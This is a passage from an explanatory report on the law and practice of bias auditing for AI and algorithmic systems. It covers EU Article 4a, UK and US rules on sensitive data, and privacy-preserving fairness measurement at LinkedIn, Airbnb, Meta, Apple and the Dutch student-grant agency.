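Deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, must also be looking for bias likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The preamble also calls bias detection a substantial public interest, which connects Article 4a to the GDPR's exception for such interests. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the organisation must, for example, tell people how it uses their data.

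Suppose an employer in Dublin wants to know whether its screening tool rejects too many applicants from ethnic minorities. Under the first condition, a regulator could reasonably ask why the employer didn't try a name-swap test, which needs no special category data. The employer could answer that such a test would miss a tool that marks applicants down for certain schools or career paths, and it would have to record that answer.

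The deletion rule fits a single audit better than continuous monitoring. If the employer finds a gap, fixes it and deletes the data, it has to collect new data to learn whether the gap has returned. It can keep anonymous totals, which are enough to compare selection rates over time. The betting test from the previous section suits this rule because it doesn't need old records. The hospital has to keep its record of a pair's race until it knows each patient's outcome, but can delete it once the auditor has updated the sceptic's wealth and next bet.

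Article 4a lets an organisation process data without consent, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer a question about their religion. An employer also can't simply run applicants' photographs through software that guesses their race, because the AI Act prohibits systems that sort individuals by race using biometric data such as facial images (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired collections of images, so a test like *Gender Shades*, which labelled photographs to check a system's accuracy, should still be possible. The ban doesn't mention names, which aren't biometric data.

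Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but explicitly creates no obligation to do so. Providers of high-risk systems have a duty to examine their data for bias. For stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, the same regulation postponed the start of that duty to 2 December 2027. Providers can already use Article 4a to prepare.

### Can an outside auditor see the data?

Read literally, the fourth condition stops an employer from sending data on applicants' ethnic origins to an independent auditor, while New York City requires an independent audit.

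"Other parties" in Article 4a could be read more narrowly. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, which are companies that handle data only on another organisation's instructions. If "other parties" excludes them too, an auditor could see the data while acting as the employer's processor. This reading is sensible, since otherwise a company couldn't even store the data with a cloud provider. But Article 4a uses a different phrase from the GDPR and doesn't define it. An independent auditor might also decide for itself which data to examine and why, in which case it may no longer count as a processor.

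The condition could also make it harder for deployers and providers to cooperate. A hospital apparently can't send its patient file to the manufacturer under Article 4a, even when only the manufacturer can change the model. Outside researchers like Obermeyer and colleagues would probably need to rely on the GDPR's research exception instead.

CDEI's report explored another arrangement, in which an intermediary holds demographic data for the organisations that need it. This would keep ethnicity out of an employer's files, which is arguably safer, but the intermediary would very likely count as another party. For now, the cautious approach is for the deployer to run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only totals for each group. The auditor then has to trust that the deployer used the complete data, unless they use technical methods such as secure computation. Data protection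 authorities can still inspect the records, because their powers come from the GDPR.

Official guidance may settle some of this. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2026 that the European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act. The guidelines would cover bias detection and could be final by the end of that year.

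### Objections to Article 4a

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the proposal. They supported its general aim but wanted to restore the word "strictly", which the Commission's draft had dropped from the necessity test. Matheson's *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal* reports that they also wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they asked lawmakers to confirm that data protection authorities would remain the main supervisors of this processing.

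The final text restored the strict necessity requirement and added an example about permits and licences. It lists the kinds of harm that count but doesn't specify how serious they must be.

Europe's equality bodies and human rights institutions broadly endorsed the extension too, but warned that it could make collecting sensitive data normal. Their joint statement, which the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) forwarded in its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), distinguishes between collecting data to audit an existing system and collecting it to develop a new one. The bodies accept that both can be legitimate, but want any processing tied to specific duties to prevent discrimination. Article 4a doesn't tie deployers' processing to such duties, so an employer could gather data on its workers' religion, find a gap between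 groups and do nothing without breaching the article.

Campaign groups were more hostile. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital-rights and human-rights organisations, argues that pseudonymisation gives weak protection because AI tools can increasingly work out whom a record describes. It also points to a gap in oversight, because most of the AI Act's other requirements don't apply to systems that aren't high-risk. One of the nine, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), argues in its own *AI Omnibus* that the extension conflicts with the principle that organisations should hold as little personal data as possible.

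The European Disability Forum (EDF) objects that organisations can use disability data without consent and will largely police themselves. EDF's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* gives the example of developers who use recordings of people with unusual speech to improve a product, without paying the speakers or giving them any control. More than 80 children's organisations and experts had asked lawmakers to exclude children's data, but Article 4a does not exclude it.

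The criticism of oversight is hard to answer. A company must record its reasons for using the data, and an authority can demand those records, but only if it knows the company is using Article 4a. If consent were required, though, the people who trust an organisation least would be missing from its figures. That justifies using data without consent to measure a gap, but it is a much weaker justification in the forum's speech example, where the developer wants the recordings to build a better product and could ask people and pay them.

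### The United Kingdom's equality condition

Britain kept the GDPR's ban when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception for equality monitoring. An organisation may process data on ethnic origin, religious or philosophical belief, health or sexual orientation where this is necessary to check whether groups have equal opportunities or treatment, and where the purpose is to promote or maintain that equality. The exception applies to any decision, whether or not AI was involved, and has no rule like the EU's against access by other parties.

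In Britain, organisations can't use monitoring data to make decisions about particular individuals. An employer can compare interview rates by ethnicity, for example, but it can't use the monitoring answers to choose who to interview. Organisations also can't process the data in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and anyone can tell an organisation in writing to stop using their data.

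Some UK organisations have to check for differences between groups. Public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. In Northern Ireland, employers with more than ten staff must monitor whether their workers come from the Protestant or Catholic community as evidence of fair employment, although much of Europe closely guards this type of data.

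### Who may ask in the United States

American law has no general ban on holding data about race, but it has detailed rules for lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. This was originally meant to prevent discrimination by keeping the information from lenders. But when someone applies for a mortgage on their main home, the regulation requires the lender to ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor its decisions. The applicant may decline to answer.

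Researchers know much more about racial gaps in mortgages than in car loans, where they have to estimate borrowers' race with methods such as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

Regulation B also lets lenders ask about race in a "self-test" of their own compliance. If a test shows that a violation probably occurred and the lender takes suitable corrective action, the results are privileged, which means regulators and applicants generally can't obtain them. But the test must create new information, such as by sending trained testers to apply for loans. An analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify, so the privilege wouldn't usually cover an ordinary comparison of approval rates.

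About 20 states have general privacy laws that apply outside lending, and most of these laws require consent before a company uses data on a consumer's racial or ethnic origin. Most don't cover employees or job applicants, although California's does.

### The federal retreat and the states

President Trump signed the order against disparate-impact enforcement, Executive Order 14281, in April 2025. The order gave such cases low priority and instructed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. The EEOC then told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil-rights rules for organisations that receive its funding.

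Employers also have fewer federal reasons to collect the data. In January 2025, the president revoked a 1965 executive order that had led large federal contractors to track applicants by race and sex. The EEOC plans to repeal the Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers to keep records showing a selection procedure's impact on each group.

Workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over pursue a collective claim under age discrimination law, alleging that screening tools from the software company Workday had disadvantaged them.

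Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government:

- California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the lack of it. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years.
- Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not they intended it.
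- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that also apply to automated hiring tools.

Connecticut's law, described earlier, will also let courts consider bias testing. In December 2025, another executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In late 2026, an American employer is therefore unlikely to face a federal investigation over a statistical gap alone, but may still face a private lawsuit or state case.

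California requires employers to keep decision data for four years, while Article 4a requires them to delete special category data once they have corrected the bias. A company with staff in both California and Ireland could probably comply with both rules by keeping separate files for each place.

### When a measured gap becomes evidence

Suppose an employer finds that its hiring tool advances women at 0.72 times the rate of men. The vendor offers another version that predicts performance equally well and has a ratio of 0.90, but the employer keeps the old one. If rejected women sue, their lawyers can ask for the employer's internal reports. The 0.72 ratio would help them show that the tool causes a disparity, and the comparison with the other version would help them show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

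The reports alone wouldn't prove that the employer meant to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent requires more than knowing a policy will disadvantage women. Still, a jury may think badly of an employer that knew about a gap for years and did nothing.

Employers often ask a lawyer to commission the analysis, because American law protects confidential legal advice. This may keep the lawyer's report out of court, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. The other side can demand the names, addresses and results of all applicants, estimate their race with BISG and calculate the gap itself. If the employer later relies on its testing as a defence, it may have to disclose the unfavourable results too.

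In the EU, a claimant who presents facts suggesting discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer, and national courts may accept statistics as such facts. A measured gap between groups could therefore force an employer to justify its tool. But an employer that keeps no figures still runs some risk. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an employer doesn't have to tell a rejected applicant whom it hired, but that a court may hold it against the employer if it refuses to give any information.

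Not measuring also lets the harm grow. If a tool unlawfully rejects 200 people a year, an employer may face claims from 200 people if it finds the problem after one year, and from up to 1,000 if it finds it after five. The fear that Andrus and Villeneuve describe is most justified when a company measures a gap and has no plan to respond. A deployer can reduce that risk by deciding before the first test how it will respond to a gap.

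### When the remedy is itself unlawful

The quickest way to close a gap between groups is often illegal. Suppose a hiring tool advances everyone who scores at least 70, and the employer could equalise men's and women's selection rates by lowering the cut-off for women to 67. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits American employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A man who scored 68 could sue, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

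Discarding the results can be unlawful too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court said a city could throw out an exam because of its racial results only if it had a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A statistical gap alone wasn't enough. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. It is therefore legally safer to check a tool before using it, and to change it for future applicants, than to reverse decisions that people have already relied on.

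European law allows more positive action, but it also has limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. British employers may prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group only if the candidates really are equally qualified. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed the same stages, then favoured minority candidates among them. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled that the force had discriminated against a white, heterosexual man it rejected.

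A change that applies the same rule to everyone is usually safer. If a screening tool rejects people with career breaks and those breaks don't predict performance, the employer can ignore them for both men and women. *Ricci* leaves open how far an American employer may go in choosing one such rule over another to reduce a racial gap. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion suggests that the current administration would view such a choice with suspicion. An employer is in a better position if it can show that the new rule predicts performance at least as well as the old one.

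## Measuring gaps without exposing individual records

A company can compare racial groups without letting its staff see any individual's race next to that person's results. It can encrypt the records, deliberately falsify some of them, or have another organisation do the counting. These methods make leaks and misuse less likely, but most make the measured gap less accurate, especially for small groups.

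### How LinkedIn joins its records

LinkedIn has survey answers on race for only about 6 percent of its US members, so it estimates race for the rest with BISG. Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn combines the two sources to check AI systems that rank members or recommend things to them.

Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier version of the system, and the simpler designs the company first considered and rejected, in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*. One was to infer race from members' affiliations on the site, which would have meant assigning a race to people. Another was to correct the survey for differences between members who answered and those who didn't. With that correction, the engineers could find the direction of bias but not its size, and they would have had to recalibrate it for every AI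 system. They also considered storing survey answers after falsifying some of them, but didn't want to keep a permanent file of false labels.

The final design divides the data between two teams. The testing team has the race probabilities, and the product team has the AI system's scores and outcomes. A test works like this:

1. The testing team randomly changes some of the survey answers, adds BISG probabilities for other members, and lowers any probability above 0.825.
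2. It encrypts the member IDs and the race probabilities with different keys, sends both to the product team, and deletes its unencrypted copy.
3. The product team adds a second layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
4. The product team also encrypts its own member IDs and outcomes and sends them over. The testing team adds a second layer to these IDs.
5. The testing team matches rows that have the same doubly encrypted ID, then deletes the IDs.
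6. It decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to calculate weighted totals of the outcomes, which are still encrypted.
7. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

The matching works because the order of the two encryptions doesn't matter. Suppose encrypting an ID means raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The testing team's key is 5, the product team's key is 7, and a member's ID is 3. The testing team turns 3 into 13 (3⁵ is 243, which leaves 13), and the product team turns 13 into 9. If the product team goes first, it turns 3 into 2, and the testing team turns 2 into 9. Both files now contain a 9, so the rows match, although neither team has seen the other's key. LinkedIn uses a similar operation on an elliptic curve, and reversing that operation without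 the key is practically impossible.

Step 6 relies on additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Suppose three members' probabilities of being Black are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.12, and the AI system recommended the first and third. The testing team multiplies the probabilities by 100, because the method needs whole numbers. It then calculates two encrypted totals, 75 + 12 = 87 for the recommended members and 75 + 20 + 12 = 107 for all three. The product team decrypts both and divides the first by the second, which gives a recommendation rate of 81 percent for Black members.

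The testing team first multiplies both totals by the same random number, which hides the totals but keeps their ratio. If that number is 7, the product team sees 609 and 749. This protection is weak because the product team could recover the original totals by dividing both numbers by their largest common divisor, 7. That does little harm when the totals cover thousands of people.

Totals can still expose someone if the product team runs one test on 1,000 members and another on 999 of them, since the difference between the two totals depends on the missing person. LinkedIn therefore sets a minimum number of records, requires approval for new tests, and doesn't allow repeated tests with only a few people swapped. Members can also opt out of these measurements.

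### The cost of noise

The random changes in step 1 give survey respondents some deniability. Differential privacy measures this protection with a number called epsilon (ε), and a lower epsilon means more privacy. For any recorded answer and any two possible true answers, A and B,

P(recorded answer | true answer A) ≤ e^ε × P(recorded answer | true answer B)

With six racial categories, LinkedIn's method keeps the true answer with probability

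e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

LinkedIn uses an epsilon of 4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, it keeps an answer 94.74 percent of the time and changes it to each of the five other categories 1.05 percent of the time. A record that reads "Black" is 90 times as likely to come from someone who answered "Black" as from someone who answered "white", so the protection is fairly weak by itself. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this epsilon is high, and rely on encryption and deletion for most of the protection.

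Changing even a small share of labels can make the records for a small group mostly wrong. Suppose 10,000 people answer the survey and 100 of them belong to one group. About 95 of the 100 keep their true label, but 1.05 percent of the other 9,900 people wrongly receive that label. This adds about 104 false records, so more than half of the people recorded in the group don't belong to it.

If an AI system selects 30 percent of the group and 50 percent of everyone else, the false records raise the group's measured rate to about 40 percent, hiding half of the gap. An analyst can correct this, because the chance of each change is known:

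corrected count = (recorded count − 0.0105 × everyone's count) / 0.937

The 0.937 is the difference between the chance of keeping a true label, 0.9474, and the chance of receiving a particular false one, 0.0105. With 199 people recorded in the group, the formula gives about 100 true members. The analyst then applies the formula to the selected people. About 80.5 of the 199 recorded members and 4,980 of all 10,000 respondents were selected, so the formula gives about 30 selected members. On average, the correction recovers both the group's size and its 30 percent selection rate.

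The correction can't recover the lost precision, because the number of false records varies by chance. The corrected group size is typically wrong by about 11 people, and the noise alone typically moves the corrected selection rate by 6 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how many unaltered answers would give an equally precise rate.

| True group size among 10,000 people | True records kept | False records added | Equivalent number of unaltered answers |
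|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 104 | about 37 |
| 500 | 474 | 100 | about 365 |
| 2,000 | 1,895 | 84 | about 1,780 |

A stricter setting would make small groups almost impossible to measure. With an epsilon of 1, the group of 100 would keep about 35 true records and gain about 1,280 false ones.

A company loses much less accuracy if it keeps the true answers and adds noise only to the final totals. At the same epsilon of 4.5, the usual way of adding that noise would change a count by about 0.3 people instead of 11. The disadvantage is that someone has to hold the true answers.

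Correcting for random changes also can't fix a survey whose respondents are unrepresentative. In a sample measurement, LinkedIn's system estimated that 23.3 percent of white members and 21.9 percent of Black members held senior roles. A separate analysis of survey respondents alone put the figures at 34.6 and 33.4 percent. The respondents seem to be unusually senior, which the correction would not reveal.

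Osoba and colleagues don't describe a correction for the changed answers. This probably matters little for many tests, because only 6 percent of members answered the survey and LinkedIn changes about one in 19 of their answers. It matters more for small groups that BISG identifies badly, because the survey is the best evidence about them.

Lowering the highest probabilities may distort the results more. LinkedIn does this so that nobody can tell survey answers from confident estimates, but someone who answered "Black" then counts as less than 0.825 of a Black member, and the remainder goes to the other groups. A test that used only survey answers from two equally large groups would measure a 10-point gap between them as 6.5 points or less.

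Repeated testing can weaken the privacy protection too. If LinkedIn draws new random changes for each test, the epsilons add up, so two tests have a combined epsilon of 9. An insider who could link one member's records across ten tests could guess the member's real answer by taking the most common one. Deleting the IDs makes such linking harder.

### LinkedIn's results

Osoba and colleagues report two tests on systems in use, and both systems passed. The first test, on a system that ranks members, compared neighbours in the ranking to see which turned out to be more relevant. If members of one group are regularly more relevant than the people ranked just above them, the system is ranking that group too low. The researchers found no significant sign of this in the top six ranks for either of the two classes they compared.

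One class consisted of Black, Hispanic and Native American members, and the other of everyone else. Keeping all six categories would have required enough neighbours from each of 15 pairs of groups. Merging the categories made the test better at detecting a difference between the two classes, but the test couldn't show differences within a class, such as whether the system treated Asian members worse than white members.

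The pass mark for this test is lenient. Suppose each person in a ranking is normally 5 points more relevant than the next, but the system underrates one class by 3 points. The average difference in relevance is then 2 points when a member of that class comes second in a pair and 8 points when she comes first. The system passes because neither number is negative, although comparing them would reveal the bias.

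The second system recommends items to members. The researchers compared ranking quality across all six categories, using a score that is higher when the most useful items appear near the top. They calculated a 96 percent confidence interval for each category by repeatedly resampling the encrypted records. The intervals overlapped, so they concluded there was no significant difference.

Checking whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap can miss a real difference. Suppose a system serves 50 percent of one group well and 45 percent of another, with 1,000 people in each. The 95 percent intervals, 46.9 to 53.1 and 41.9 to 48.1, overlap, but a z-test of the difference gives 2.24, which is statistically significant. For two groups of similar size, the gap must be about 40 percent larger to separate the intervals than to be significant on the z-test.

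The stricter standard is somewhat justified for six groups, because 15 comparisons create many chances for a false alarm. At the 96 percent level, it is about as strict as dividing a 5 percent error rate among the 15 comparisons. It is too strict for comparing only two groups, and a very small group's interval will usually overlap with the others even if the system serves that group badly. Osoba and colleagues report the verdicts without the groups' scores, so it is hard to judge how large a gap the tests could have missed. The intervals also leave out the error in BISG's estimates.

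Every group in the racial test scored below 80 percent of the average for the system's full test data. The researchers think this is because the racial test covered a different set of people. It excluded members outside the United States and, because of local privacy laws, residents of some states. LinkedIn can compare racial groups among the remaining members, but the result may not apply to the people the test left out.

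The system was also expensive to build. Testing and debugging the exchange between two parties cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system with one party.

### Airbnb's perceived-race labels

Airbnb has an outside partner assess what race people are likely to perceive its guests to be. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, which Airbnb calls Project Lighthouse. The company built it after Black travellers reported that hosts had turned them away because of their race.

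Airbnb first counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. It then replaces each guest's ID with a random number and sends the partner that number, the guest's first name and their profile photo in a file that only the partner can decrypt. People at the partner label each guest's perceived race and return only the random numbers and labels. Airbnb joins the labels to the booking counts, then deletes the random numbers.

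An unusual booking history could still identify someone, so Airbnb first makes the data k-anonymous, meaning that every row matches at least k − 1 others, apart from race. In an example with k = 2, two guests each have one acceptance, but one has one rejection and the other has two. Airbnb records both as having one acceptance and 1.5 rejections. Two other guests already have identical counts. Airbnb removes the row for a fifth guest because their 11 acceptances are so unusual.

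K-anonymity doesn't hide a guest's race label if everyone in the matching set has the same one, because knowing the set then reveals the label. Airbnb changes one label at random in any such set. These false labels shrink the measured gaps between groups, but Airbnb seldom needs them where thousands of guests share the same counts, because those sets usually contain more than one race.

Basu and colleagues used between 150,000 and 600,000 booking requests to simulate how much this protection would weaken experiments on reducing the gap in acceptance rates. The smallest effect that an experiment could reliably detect grew by up to 0.25 percentage points with k set to 5 or 10, and by 0.25 to 0.50 points with k set to 100. Larger samples can make up for this. Airbnb can't check the loss directly by comparing the anonymised racial data with the originals, because it never holds the originals.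 *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025) describes measuring it instead on data that identify guests but contain nothing about race.

The project found a modest gap in booking success. Airbnb reports that guests perceived as white succeeded in booking 94.1 percent of the time in 2021, in a sample of 750,000 requests. Its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) puts the rate for guests perceived as Black 2.7 points lower. By 2023 the rates were 96.2 and 94.8 percent, a gap of 1.4 points.

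Most of that improvement came from fewer failed bookings for everyone. In 2021, Black guests failed to book 8.6 percent of the time and white guests 5.9 percent, so Black guests were 1.46 times as likely to fail. In 2023, the failure rates were 5.2 and 3.8 percent, and Black guests were still 1.37 times as likely to fail. The gap nearly halved in percentage points, as Airbnb says, but the relative risk fell much less. The figures also include bookings that don't need a host's approval, so they don't measure discrimination by hosts alone.

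Airbnb's labels no longer match what hosts see. The partner labels guests using both photo and name, but in 2018 Airbnb began hiding photos until the host accepts a booking, so hosts now decide after seeing a first name but no photo. If hosts discriminate by name, these labels will understate the effect, as grouping applicants by self-identified race did in the earlier hiring example.

### Meta's housing advertisements

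Meta uses group estimates to adjust its system as well as to measure it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department alleged that Meta's delivery software showed housing advertisements to an audience whose mix of sex and estimated race differed from that of the eligible audience. In a settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that adjusts delivery to make the two audiences more similar.

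The settlement calls this difference a variance. For example, if women make up half of the eligible audience but 43 percent of those who see an advertisement, the variance is 7 percent. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023) reports targets for advertisements that Meta displayed more than 1,000 times. The variance by sex had to be below 10 percent for 82.6 percent of these advertisements by the end of April 2023, and for 91.7 percent by the end of that year.

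Meta estimates race with a version of BISG that includes differential privacy. Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that Meta's method adds noise to totals, while LinkedIn's changes individual survey answers. Osoba and colleagues think LinkedIn's method gives the stronger privacy guarantee because it protects each answer before anyone combines the data, but it also reduces accuracy more.

Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met the targets for January to April 2023 and again for May to August 2024. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

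The targets still allowed large variances for up to 8.3 percent of the advertisements at the end of 2023. They also compare an advertisement's viewers only with its eligible audience, so if an advertiser chooses a mostly white audience, Meta can meet the target by showing the advertisement to mostly white people. Meeting the target also doesn't show that more Black families found homes.

### Apple's federated statistics

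Federated statistics leave the raw data on people's devices. Apple used them for IDs in Wallet, which lets people in the United States add an official identity card to an iPhone. According to Partnership on AI, Apple and the states that issue the cards wanted to know whether some groups had more trouble adding them.

In a system of this kind, a phone might record its owner's age band and whether adding the card failed. The phone would randomly alter the record before sending it to a server, which would combine the altered records into totals. There would be no central file of true answers to steal. As with LinkedIn's survey, the noise would matter little for a group of a million people but a great deal for a group of 100. The phone would also need to know its owner's group, and an American driving licence usually gives a sex and a date of birth but not a race.

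Partnership on AI studied the project together with Apple and provides a funding disclosure about their relationship. Its findings are more about the method than any gap. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* concludes that the technique doesn't remove every risk of collecting demographic data, and recommends that organisations first agree on what kind of fairness they want to measure. Apple used the statistics as one part of a wider assessment that also included user testing before release, according to Partnership on AI's *How to Analyze Data While Preserving User Privacy*.

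### The Dutch student-grant algorithm

A national statistics office can also do the counting. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used an algorithm to look for students who claimed the extra money while living at home. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those registered close to their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

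DUO's algorithm was a simple set of rules that didn't use ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored more than 350,000 students and that its unequal effects went unnoticed for over ten years. Journalists found signs of a problem in 2023, but DUO had no data on students' origins. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports that the early evidence relied on surnames and people's assessments.

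Statistics Netherlands had data on where students and their parents were born. In May 2024 it gave DUO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit counts of students by origin at each stage of the process. It reported only groups of more than ten people and rounded the counts to the nearest ten, so DUO never received an individual student's origin. Rounding changes a count by at most five, less than the typical error from LinkedIn's noise in the example of 100 people, but it doesn't set a mathematical limit on what someone could learn by combining many tables.

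Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed the totals. Its main results cover 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014. Of these students, 22 percent were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. The table compares this 22 percent with students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Rate relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The algorithm classed the student as high risk | 2.0 times |
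| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| Staff selected the student, among those classed as high risk | 5.5 times |
| Staff selected the student, among those classed as low risk | 1.8 times |
| The student had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Most of the disparity arose when staff chose among the students the algorithm had flagged, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed it. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. The instructions they followed may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from visits.

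The last row is harder to interpret. Students of non-European origin were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing, so visits to them apparently found misuse more often. This doesn't establish that they broke the rules more often, because the random sample of students was too small to measure that and the researchers couldn't check whether the visits themselves were biased.

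Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the problem without data on students' origins. Their software repeatedly divided the students into clusters and searched for one that the algorithm flagged unusually often. The students in the cluster it found were more often in vocational education and lived near their parents, which matched the group identified from the official totals. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the algorithm scored students on those same characteristics. Without the totals, the researchers couldn't have confirmed how the cluster related to students' origins.

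The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before the totals were available. The totals then showed how large the disparity was and where it arose. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found DUO had chosen its risk factors from "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. In November 2024 the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science decided to cancel all the fines and repayment demands from this process, which affected about 10,000 students.

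The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) accepts that the state is also liable for damages. It offers €500 to about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 who were penalised. Those who were penalised can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects the scheme to cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and accepts that some of the money will go to students who did break the rules.

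### Categories, trust and verification

An encrypted calculation can still use the wrong categories. LinkedIn still uses the 1997 racial categories, which count people of Middle Eastern descent as white. An analyst with ordinary records could regroup people and repeat the calculation, but LinkedIn deletes the individual records after each test, so it has to choose the right groups beforehand or start again. The Dutch totals have a similar problem, because they count students whose grandparents were immigrants as having Dutch origin.

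These systems also require people to trust whoever runs them. LinkedIn's two teams have the same employer, which could tell them to share their keys. It could also run BISG on its list of members without using the encrypted system. The design therefore protects members mainly from curious employees and stolen files, and much less from a decision by the company. Airbnb could link labels to guests if its partner returned the photos with the labels, and it relies on a contract and security reviews to prevent this. Statistics Netherlands offered stronger protection, because it already held the sensitive data and was separate from the agency under investigation.

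A company can also choose which systems to test and which results to publish. Encryption makes such choices harder to check. LinkedIn's testing team can't see the outcomes that the product team sends, so it might not notice if some were missing. Once the teams have deleted their files, nobody can repeat the test on the same data. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer of Meta's system, relied on Meta's account of how the company and the Justice Department had set some of the privacy parameters.

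An outside auditor could test the calculation with invented records. LinkedIn's engineers ran such a test themselves, using 40,000 artificial rankings with known differences between groups, and the encrypted calculation matched the right answers to within 0.0003. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the real data are complete. To allow that check, the company could give a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the outcome file before each test. An inspector with access to the company's ordinary business records could later rebuild the file and compare fingerprints.
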